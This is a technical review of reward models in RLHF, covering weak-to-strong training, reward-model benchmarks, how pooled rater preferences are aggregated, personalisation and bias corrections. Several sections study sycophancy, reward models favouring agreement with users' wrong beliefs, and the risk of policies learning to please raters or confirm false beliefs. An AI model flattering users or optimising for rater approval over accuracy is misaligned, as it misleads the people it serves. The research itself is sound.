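The students usually still outperformed their teachers on datasets they had not trained on, although the lead ranged from zero to almost 6 points. On average, they scored 6.4 points below the ceiling on these datasets. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those points to the weak labels, since students trained on the original labels also performed poorly on unfamiliar datasets.

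They got better results by penalising the student when its internal representations drifted from those of the pretrained model. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, a set of helpfulness comparisons, the lead over the teacher grew from 1.7 to 3.6 points on the same dataset and from 1.5 to 8.2 on Anthropic's helpfulness data. This supports the idea that the pretrained model already contains much of what it needs to judge answers, and that training on narrow data can damage it. The method was not always reliable. The Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did 2.6 points worse than its teacher on Anthropic's data. As in the ChatGPT experiment, the standard was each dataset's preference labels.

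The gap on preference data is not inherently hard to close. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with 4 billion, and tested them partly on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, two benchmarks for reward models. Two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a total of 800 hours and recovered 97%. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in checking maths and 47% in checking code.

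One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78% on the preference data, shows how a student can tell when to overrule its teacher. It combines the student's own initial opinion with an estimate of how reliable the teacher is on that kind of pair. Suppose the student gives answer A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right on 60% of such pairs, the odds in favour of A are

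$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} \approx 2.7$$

or a probability of 73%, so the student should stay with A. If the teacher is right 95% of the time, the probability of A falls to 17% and the student should accept the label. The method trains the student on these probabilities, then uses the improved student to estimate the teacher's reliability again.

The calculation depends on the student having a clear preference. If the student gave A only a 55% chance, even the 60%-reliable teacher would change its answer. This seems to explain why the method gained only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise, when the researchers tried it on helpfulness data with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. They report that the untrained model's own preferences were too weak to correct many labels, and they suspect that letting the model reason before choosing would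 have produced stronger ones.

The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and learn how much of the gap they had recovered. Calculating that figure requires the true labels, which a developer with fallible raters would not have. The maths result is reassuring because the method came from the chat data, though the researchers allowed its settings to be tuned again.

### Benchmarks with checkable answers

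*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses new human prompts, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), the benchmark has 1,865 cases covering factuality, focus, maths, precise instructions, safety and ties. Outside the section on ties, a reward model has to score one good answer above three worse ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model that got each comparison right 90% of the time, independently, would rank the good answer first in only 73% of cases.

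Fein and colleagues ran their five reward models on it. The old DeBERTa model scored 26.4%, hardly better than chance. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B scored 69.8%, AllenAI-Llama-8B 79.8%, Skywork-Qwen-8B 85.4% and Skywork-Llama-8B 89.4%. Skywork-Llama-8B led the public ranking at the time, yet it was worse than Skywork-Qwen-8B at recognising correct solutions to school maths problems, so the overall score does not measure one general ability to tell right from wrong.

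RM-Bench addresses the concern that a reward model might do well by judging appearances. According to *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, it tests whether they detect subtle changes in content and whether differences in style bias their scores. A reward model that only favors polished answers should fail when the polished answer contains the error.

A high score on such a benchmark is good evidence that a reward model can judge the task, but much weaker evidence that it has surpassed its raters, because that depends on who labelled the training data. If experts chose the better answers, or a program checked the solutions, a reward model could do very well just by copying its labels. If another AI labelled the data, the reward model may have got its ability from that AI. The Skywork models that did best here belong to a series whose training data people and AI curated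 together.

To show that a reward model judges better than its raters, researchers would have to train it only on those raters' choices and then give both the same test. If the raters were right on 80% of the pairs and the reward model on 89%, the improvement would have to come from averaging or from the base model. Fein and colleagues report no such comparison with their scores, and making one for the newer models would not be easy because their labels came from so many sources.

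Some of the benchmark's labels can be verified, such as the answer to a sum, but others depend on a policy that sensible people may dispute, such as whether an assistant should refuse a borderline request. A high score on safety questions may therefore show agreement with the benchmark's designers more than knowledge of a fact.

A reward model that is more accurate on a benchmark may not work better in training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to give worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues, however, report that a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 correlates strongly with how well it performs in later use.

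### Reward models that reason first

Ordinary reward models score an answer immediately, like a hurried rater who has no chance to redo a calculation. *Think Twice* (2025) distinguishes these models from generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score, and from reasoning reward models, which explicitly work through the problem before judging. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), the model first makes five quick attempts in parallel and uses their agreement to decide whether longer reasoning is worth the extra computation.

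Reasoning makes a model more likely to identify the correct answer, but the training labels still determine whether it is rewarded for choosing that answer. *Reason Only When Needed* trains on a mixture of maths, code and general preference data. On a maths pair with a verified label, reasoning that finds the mistake leads to the rewarded verdict. But when raters believed a confident falsehood and preferred it, training rewards the model for preferring it too, so the model could learn to use its reasoning to predict what raters like.

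*Libra* (2025) avoids this by taking people's preferences out of the training signal. The model writes a judgment of each attempted solution to a problem with a known answer, and its developers use that answer to determine whether the judgment was right. They report that a 32-billion-parameter version specialising in maths achieved the best results to date on their own benchmark. The system is designed to model the task. It is not a reward model in the usual RLHF sense, since it doesn't learn to predict anyone's choice, and the approach works only where answers can be verified.

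### After removing the dislike of hedging

Fein and colleagues found signs that ordinary reward models hold task knowledge that their scores had largely hidden. They removed the component of each model's internal activity that distinguished hedged answers from direct ones, using a method that a later section explains. They then compared direct and hedged versions of the correct answer again, separating the questions where the model had originally ranked the correct answer first from those where it had not.

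The table shows how often each reward model preferred the direct version, as a simple average over the four tests.

| Reward model | Before, ranked correctly | Before, ranked wrongly | After, ranked correctly | After, ranked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 70% | 54% | 59% | 40% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 99% | 91% | 63% | 39% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 97% | 92% | 68% | 48% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 95% | 74% | 72% | 33% |
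| Skywork-Llama-8B | 98% | 94% | 65% | 39% |

After the correction, all five models favoured direct answers on questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on questions they had ranked wrongly. The only two exceptions on individual tests were in maths, where Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the direct version on 61% of the problems it had ranked wrongly and Skywork-Llama-8B on 51%.

The correction is unlikely to have created this pattern. The component came from comparing direct and hedged versions of the same answer, and those comparisons contain no information about whether the answer is right. The difference also existed before the correction. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the gap between 98% and 94% before the correction and the gap between 65% and 39% after it are both about 1.1 in log-odds, although the second looks much larger in percentages. The removal seems mostly to have taken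 away a large, roughly constant penalty that had made the direct version win almost regardless of the question.

Burns and colleagues found a similar contrast between what a network represents and what it outputs. They trained students on weak labels for several language tasks, then used correct labels to fit a simple classifier to the students' internal activity. The classifier was right 78% of the time, clearly better than the students' own answers and not far below the 82% that students reached when trained fully on correct labels.

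Removing a preference from a reward model can also remove knowledge. When Fein and colleagues removed the components associated with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, the correlation between the preferred label and the model's success on the question rose from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B. It fell from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI-Llama-8B. In those two models, the components that carried the preference for confidence apparently also carried information about which questions the model could answer.

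The hedging test doesn't quite establish that the corrected models can tell when they are unsure, because both versions contained the correct answer. A reward model that ranked this answer below another option might have been uncertain, or it might have firmly favoured the wrong option and scored the right one higher when it was hedged. To distinguish these cases, researchers would need to hedge the wrong answer that the model had ranked first. Fein and colleagues report results for hedged wrong answers only for all questions combined.

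A good model of raters could produce the same pattern, because people probably prefer an answer stated plainly when they believe it and hedged when they doubt it. The test would suggest that the reward model had learned the task rather than the raters' opinions if, on questions that most raters get wrong, it still preferred the correct answer stated plainly and the popular mistake stated with doubt. Fein and colleagues used questions with known answers but did not measure which ones people get wrong.

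## Whose preferences the score represents

A reward model's input usually doesn't include who made each choice, so training combines all the raters' preferences into a single set of scores. InstructGPT's reward model predicted the choices of contractors left out of its training data almost as well as those of contractors included in it, but OpenAI had selected all of them by the same criteria. When raters want different things, the scores can reflect preferences that most of them don't share.

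### Different datasets, different tastes

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven public datasets for preferences without deciding beforehand what to look for. For each pair of answers, they converted both into embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that represent meaning, and subtracted one from the other. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences, a small network that has to rebuild its input from a few active features, about four out of 32 per pair. Because so few are active at once, each feature tends to stand for one recognisable difference, such as the use of emojis. A language model described each feature, and the researchers kept the descriptions that matched the feature on new pairs.

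They then estimated how each feature affects people's choices:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\Delta\ell)$$

Here $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ answer A has than the other answer, and $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in their lengths. Including $\Delta\ell$ keeps the estimate from simply reflecting a preference for long answers. The table gives some of the results. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and in the Reddit data the preferred comment is the one with more upvotes.

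| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Arena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Avoids sexual or intimate roleplay | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
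| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or an informal tone | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |

Arena's voters tend to vote against refusals, often when the other answer is toxic, while the crowdworkers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset tend to reject answers that comply with harmful requests. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. These differences may reflect the instructions as well as the people, since Anthropic asked for the more harmless reply in about half of its comparisons. Developers often mix such datasets, and a reward model trained on the mixture may not match the preferences of any contributing group.

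Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2. It chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. They then reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its accuracy on safety rose to 46.2%, with no loss on the rest of the benchmark. On safety questions, the new model's score represents the researchers' preferences more than the voters'.

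The sustainability result shows how a reward model can simulate a rater with an opinion that few people hold. Movva and colleagues doubt that the annotators in Community Alignment object to environmentalism, since three-quarters describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The answers that mentioned sustainability seem to have lost because it wasn't relevant to the prompt. A reward model could still learn to give a lower score to any answer that mentions sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

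### Predicting a choice without the question

The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well the features predict choices. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a random pair in which answer A won than to a random pair in which it lost, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672, and a reward model trained on the same data averaged 0.766, so the features' improvement over guessing was about two-thirds of the reward model's. The share was only 30% on HH-RLHF, 77% on PRISM and 93% on Arena, where a short list of likes and dislikes predicted votes almost as well as the trained reward model.

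These features come from the answers alone. When the researchers included the prompt in the text they embedded, predictions did not consistently improve. Whether an answer is right or relevant depends on the question, so if choices are equally predictable without the question, much of what makes them predictable must be a general liking for certain kinds of answer.

The evidence for this is limited, though. Readers can often infer the question from the answer, as when an answer begins by discussing a trip to Rome for under $1,000. A simple formula applied to general-purpose embeddings may also be unable to check an answer against its question. The trained reward model was given the prompt and did better, but it was also a more powerful network in other ways.

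Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems. Checking an answer against the prompt should help most on those questions, and reward models have shown skill on them. The two-thirds figure therefore applies to questions of taste and judgment, and can't be used as the share of reward scores in general that comes from taste.

### Pooling as an election

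*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that a reward model trained in the standard way on raters who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The result applies to any "hidden context", the paper's term for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater was or which instructions they followed. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a network that can give each answer any score.

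The main step is short. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of raters who prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$. At the scores with the lowest loss, the slope of the loss is zero, which means that for every answer $a$

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

The left side adds up the win rates the reward model predicts for $a$ against each other answer, and the right side adds up its actual win rates. A higher score means more predicted wins, so the answer with the most actual wins must have the highest score.

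Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. If C's score is set to zero, the best fit gives B about 1.55 and A about 1.24. The reward model predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A, but only 40% do. If $\beta$ is 0.05 and the starting model produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy would produce B about 450 times as often as A.

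Including C changes which of A and B scores higher, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have scored 0.41 higher than B. Which of two answers scores higher can therefore depend on what other answers the developer happened to include.

B is a defensible winner, since nobody ranks it last while 40% of raters rank A last, and a developer might well want a compromise. But developers who train a reward model in the usual way adopt this voting rule without choosing it. The rule also rewards dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who favour A pretended to prefer C to B, the totals would be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win.

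Comparisons also don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. They would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that including this information leaves 80% of users worse off by 1 point and the other 20% better off by 10. The average gain is 1.2 points, but four out of five users vote against including it.

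Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The standard method does recover it if raters' disagreements behave like random noise that is the same for every answer. The grant example breaks this condition because one group has far more at stake.

### Scores with a spread

To detect such disagreements, Siththaranjan and colleagues had the reward model output a range of possible scores for each answer. In one version, every answer gets an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the predicted choice is

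$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Large standard deviations pull the prediction towards 50%, so the model can represent an answer that some people love and others hate.

They tested this on HH-RLHF without telling the model whether a rater had been asked for the more helpful or the more harmless reply. When they trained the model only on helpfulness comparisons, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores. The figure was 77% for harmlessness alone and 53% for the two combined, so the model's scores reflected the conflict between the instructions.

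The conflict also affected safety. The researchers tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and measured how often each model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 52% of the time when trained on helpfulness, 4% when trained on harmlessness, and 25% when trained on both. A version that outputs a range of scores for each answer, and compares answers by the bottom 1% of that range, preferred the harmful answer 13% of the time. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, two points below the ordinary model's.

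Scoring an answer by the low end of the range of ratings gives a veto to the raters who dislike it most. This is sensible when the answer contains instructions for making weapons, but it could also suppress any answer that a minority finds offensive. The spread of ratings doesn't show why raters differ, because two groups with opposite values can produce the same even split as one group of careless raters.

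### Who was asked, and what they could choose

Researchers can study these disagreements only if a dataset records who made each choice. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people born in 75 countries to surveys of their backgrounds and values. The researchers encouraged participants to talk to the AI about their values or controversial subjects. All the participants spoke English, and the sample still leans white, Western and educated.

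The participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness matter, rating their importance at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their own values, rating this at 54 on average with a standard deviation of 26. A pooled rater may therefore summarize people's views on accuracy reasonably well but their views on values poorly.

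Recruiting varied raters won't capture their different preferences if the answers they compare are all alike. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, to choose among answers that expressed different values. Preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, they nearly always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of the people. Someone grieving might want an answer that draws on their faith, but raters can't show that preference if both answers are secular.

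Asking one language model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%. The researchers then tried to train models towards particular values, using the same AI judge to label the pairs and assess the results. With PRISM's original answers, the trained models beat the untrained ones only about half the time. With the more varied answers, most methods won roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because an AI did the judging, this tests what the answers allow a model to learn, not whether people would be happier with it.

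The team used this technique to build Community Alignment, which has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. HH-RLHF has 169,352 comparisons by only 115 people. For 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, at least ten people chose among the same answers, so researchers can see how their opinions split.

### Which groups the scores match

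In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven public reward models with survey answers from different groups. Each model scored every option in a multiple-choice question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, treating them as the shares of a population choosing each option. A match of 1 means these percentages are identical to a group's actual percentages.

The match depended more on the reward model than on the group. The match with all PRISM participants together ranged from 0.73 for one model to 0.93 for another. But the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, tended to be similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67 on American opinion surveys. The models matched people from the South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst. Telling a reward model which group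 to represent made little difference.

These are old models, and Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024. If a reward model gives all the options similar scores, the percentages come out nearly even, as they would for any group with divided opinions. A match of 0.93 could therefore mean that the model scores the options almost equally. This might also explain part of the shared ranking, since all such models would match the most divided groups best. Even a close match doesn't show that members of a group labelled the training data.

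### Reward models for individual people

One alternative to pooling is to give each person their own score. Some of the differences between people are only in how they use a rating scale. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, took a reward model trained on PRISM and adjusted its score $r$ separately for each rater $j$:

$$s_j = \alpha_j\, r + \beta_j$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is high for generous raters, and the slope $\alpha_j$ is high for those who use more of the scale. Raters with few ratings get values close to the average. The adjustment reduced the typical error in predicting a rating by 8.6%, from 25.5 to 23.3 points out of 100. Accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3% because stretching and shifting a scale doesn't change which answer scores higher. Demographic characteristics could not replace data on individual raters. Of the six characteristics tested, only gender was reliably related to the offset,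 and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

Other methods change the ranking itself. Movva and colleagues found that Community Alignment's annotators differed most in whether they preferred paragraphs to bulleted lists. The average annotator disliked paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred them. Learning this one preference from 16 of a person's conversations raised the AUC by up to 1.1%.

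*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains. Its model reads some of a user's earlier choices, writes a description of the user and a list of criteria, and then scores the answers. The table compares it with a pooled Bradley-Terry model on selected users from Arena and PRISM, using 8-billion-parameter language models.

| Reward model | Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
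| Three earlier personalised methods | 57–58% | 57–58% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 16 attempts and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

Three earlier personalised methods did worse than ignoring the user's identity. P-GenRM's lead over the pooled model may come partly from reasoning before it scores, which the pooled model can't do. But when P-GenRM used only the eight similar users, without the person's own history, accuracy fell to 66.9% and 57.7%, so the individual information seems to help. The benchmark's designers also chose data that suited personalisation, so the gains may be smaller on ordinary data.

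Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found no reliable gain from adjusting weights for individual users. They combined a set of weights shared by all users with an adjustment for each user. On Community Alignment, the shared weights beat the original reward model by 3 percentage points, but adding the individual adjustments lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, well within the noise. The result was the same for users with more than 200 comparisons. For new users with five comparisons each, the adjustments lowered accuracy by 1.2 points.

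The method can find individual preferences when they are strong enough. After the researchers planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they kept the internal representations of an existing Skywork reward model fixed, and a network trained to produce one score for everyone may have lost the information that distinguishes people. They acknowledge that they could have missed preferences that are weaker or that the network represents differently. Movva and colleagues had an easier task because they adjusted only a preference they already knew was divisive.

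Eldagla and colleagues also found why LoRe, an earlier personalised method, had seemed so accurate. Its software stored chosen answers as plain text and rejected ones as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could identify the chosen answer by its punctuation. With the formatting corrected, accuracy dropped from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model.

Benchmarks for personalisation also have problems. For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write one answer that met a particular user's criteria and one that avoided them. The highest accuracy any reward model reached in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%. But the models had no information about the user in the main test, so their success must come from what the user's criteria share with general quality. Human judges also rated the answers that avoided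 the criteria somewhat lower for helpfulness, at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 or more for those that met them. The best score belonged to Gemini 3 Flash, which had written the answers.

### Personal scores and echo chambers

A reward model trained only on one user's choices can predict that user's approval better than a model trained on many raters, yet be a less accurate measure of how well a response does the task. No other raters' choices offset the user's false beliefs, so a policy trained on the score would learn to confirm what the user already thinks. If the model learns from only a few dozen choices, the user's accidental errors also average out less.

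Movva and colleagues suggest personalising only harmless features, such as the choice between paragraphs and lists, and leaving politics to the shared score. Their method makes this possible because each feature has a readable description. After two features about formatting, however, the preferences that varied most among annotators included whether an answer emphasises sustainability and whether it offers cultural or spiritual reflections. Personalising these might improve predictions further, but it could also limit people to views they already hold.

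## Removing raters' biases from the score

To correct a reward model for a rater bias, developers need a standard of quality that doesn't come from the raters' overall choices. In the earlier length example, raters chose with log-odds of $2\,\Delta q + 0.5\,\Delta \ell$. Developers can't tell from those choices alone whether the added 0.5 in log-odds per hundred extra words was a mistake or a reasonable preference for detail.

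The usual accuracy test can't show whether a correction removed only bias, because even a successful correction makes the reward model worse at predicting these raters' choices. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict the score from length alone, then retrained the reward model to fit raters' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. On Anthropic's data, accuracy rose on pairs where the rejected answer was longer. It fell on pairs where the chosen answer was longer, which made up 58% of the test data, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The researchers argue that the model stopped using length as a shortcut and lost no real skill. That is plausible, but a correction that destroyed useful information could also lower accuracy.

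### Length penalties and calibration

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed charge for every character:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \alpha\,|y|$$

Here $|y|$ is the answer's length in characters, and researchers often set $\alpha$ to 0.001. At about six characters per word, that is 0.6 points per hundred words, slightly too much for the raters in the example. The developer's choice of $\alpha$ serves as the standard of quality.

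In *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) estimate a reward model's length bias from its scores. They fit a smooth curve through the scores of many answers to find the average score at each length, then subtract that average from each answer's score. This requires no new labels or training, and correcting 300,000 answers takes 30 seconds on one processor. Across 33 reward models, the correction raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points.

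The standard here is the assumption that quality doesn't depend on length on average. If that is true in the example, the average score rises by 0.5 points per hundred words, and subtracting that trend leaves $2q$. But if longer answers in the data really are better, by 0.1 quality points per hundred words, the average score rises by 0.7 points per hundred words. Subtracting that trend leaves $2q - 0.2\,\ell$, which penalises length.

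*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested both corrections on RM-Bench. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's easy pairs, and the worse answer does in its hard pairs. A reward model that ignored style would do equally well on both kinds of pairs.

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
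|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX with length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX with calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| GRM | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM with length penalty | 84.0% | 71.6% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM with calibration | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% | 68.9% |

Calibration nearly eliminated the effect of style on the scores from GRM, a model with 2 billion parameters. It overcorrected FsfairX, which then scored plainer answers higher. Average accuracy barely changed for either model, so calibration mostly replaced one set of errors with another and did little to improve how well the models distinguish good content from bad.

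Shinoda and colleagues propose a gentler method. They find the neurons, less than 2% of the total, whose activity tracks features such as length or exclamation marks, and fix each at its median value. This avoided most of the losses on easy pairs but removed little of the bias. GRM's accuracy on hard pairs rose by only 1.9 points, and FsfairX's fell by 0.8.

They also trained a Llama 3 chatbot on preferences labelled by FsfairX. Calibration made its answers about a fifth shorter. GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred them to a reference model's answers 47.1% of the time, down from 49.7% without calibration. But the length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.8% to 43.1%. Whether calibration helped therefore depends on whether a judge should favour longer answers, and the calibration already assumed that it shouldn't.

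### Retraining on altered answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues had found that reward models disagreed with people on 39.4% of their test pairs, and they tried to fix this with new training data. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, then trained the reward model to prefer the original chosen answer to the rewritten one. They also mixed in ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena so that the model wouldn't adapt too closely to the artificial pairs.

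Disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. The benefit was uneven, with disagreement falling by 22.8 points on vagueness, 17.1 on jargon and 3.4 on length, but rising by 4.7 points on structure and 3.8 on sycophancy. The researchers explain that the retraining overcorrected because the models had already favoured structure about as often as people did, and sycophancy less often.

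This is likely because the answer with the added feature loses in every new pair. The model therefore learns that the feature is bad, when the aim is usually to make it irrelevant. The researchers set the standard of quality themselves by deciding that all five features deserve to lose, but their own human judges usually preferred structured answers.

### Removing a direction from the activations

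Fein and colleagues correct the reward model internally. Just before it produces a score, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, $h$. The researchers collect these lists for many pairs of answers that differ in one respect, such as a direct and a hedged version of the same answer. They average the hedged versions and the direct versions separately, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction $p$ that represents hedging. They then remove whatever part of $h$ lies along it:

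$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Mathematicians call this a null-space projection. In most reward models the score is a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h + b$, so the projection changes it to

$$r' = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

If a hedge moves $h$ by 2 units along $p$, and the weights give each unit −1.5 points, the hedge lowers the score by 3 points before the projection and has no effect afterwards. The projection also removes anything else that the network represents along $p$.

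The researchers set the standard through how they build the pairs. Both versions in a pair give the same answer, so the researchers can reasonably say that a hedge alone shouldn't decide the score. For length, they compared short and long correct solutions to the same maths problems.

The method reduced biases both for and against length. It removed most of DeBERTa's bias towards long answers, cutting the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. It also reduced the newer models' penalty on wordy maths solutions, which slightly raised Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation with length, from 0.27 to 0.31. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. Removing position directions made three of the five models less sensitive to the order of the options.

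The effect of the correction depends on its strength. Completely removing the component that favors "high" confidence labels had damaged two models' ability to match confidence to their own success. Removing half of it preserved that ability in Skywork-Llama-8B and improved it in AllenAI-Llama-8B, where the correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.33. Removing one and a half times the component left the correlation close to zero in all five models.

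The method worked poorly on sycophancy. When the researchers removed a direction for agreement, the reward models accepted fewer of users' wrong suggestions only if they also accepted fewer correct ones or got worse in some other way. A hedge uses much the same words whatever the question, but agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong, so a direction for removing only the faulty agreement would have to represent whether the user is right.

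### Penalising agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, had more success with a different kind of sycophancy. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity, using examples already labelled as sycophantic or not. Those labels are the outside standard. The new reward is

$$\hat r = r - \lambda S$$

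where $S$ is the probe's sycophancy score. They set $\lambda$ so that the penalty varied three-quarters as much as the original reward did among answers to the same prompt.

A language model then commented on 300 poems, sometimes after being told that the user liked or disliked the poem, and the highest-scoring of up to 32 comments was kept for each. As the number of candidates increased, the chosen comments depended more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the penalty.

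A reward model can ignore a user's fondness for a poem without losing much information about the poem's quality, but a user's answer to a factual question is often evidence of the correct answer. This may explain why a penalty worked on poems while the projection failed on suggested answers, although the two studies also used different reward models and methods. Papadatos and Freedman did not test whether their penalty would also discourage agreement with users who are right.

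Shapira and colleagues use yet another standard, the rate at which the starting model already agreed with the user. Their correction changes the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL divergence, while preventing training from raising that rate. Recall that $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average weights $e^{r/\beta}$ of agreeing and correcting answers. When $m_1$ is larger, subtracting

$$\beta \ln \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

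from every agreeing answer makes the averages equal, so training leaves the rate of agreement where it was. If agreeing answers all score one point higher than corrections, the penalty is exactly one point. The ranking within each group stays the same. But any sycophancy that the starting model already had also stays, and Sharma's team had found some in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began.

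### Correcting several biases at once

*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) chooses corrections to suit each set of answers. The researchers link directions in a reward model's activations to length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emojis. For each feature, they prepare a change to the final weights $w$ that works much like the projection above. Each change is as large as possible without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data beyond a fixed limit. Given new answers, the method applies the corrections for the features that most affect the scores, without needing to know which answers are better.

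Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points on three tests of bias. These gains are less impressive than they look. The largest was on Arena votes in which style and the preferred answer conflict, where accuracy rose from 33% to 51%, about the same as guessing. Another test was the hard part of RM-Bench, where calibration had raised FsfairX's score by 30 points but lowered it by almost as many on the easy part. A model can do better on such pairs just by giving less weight to style.

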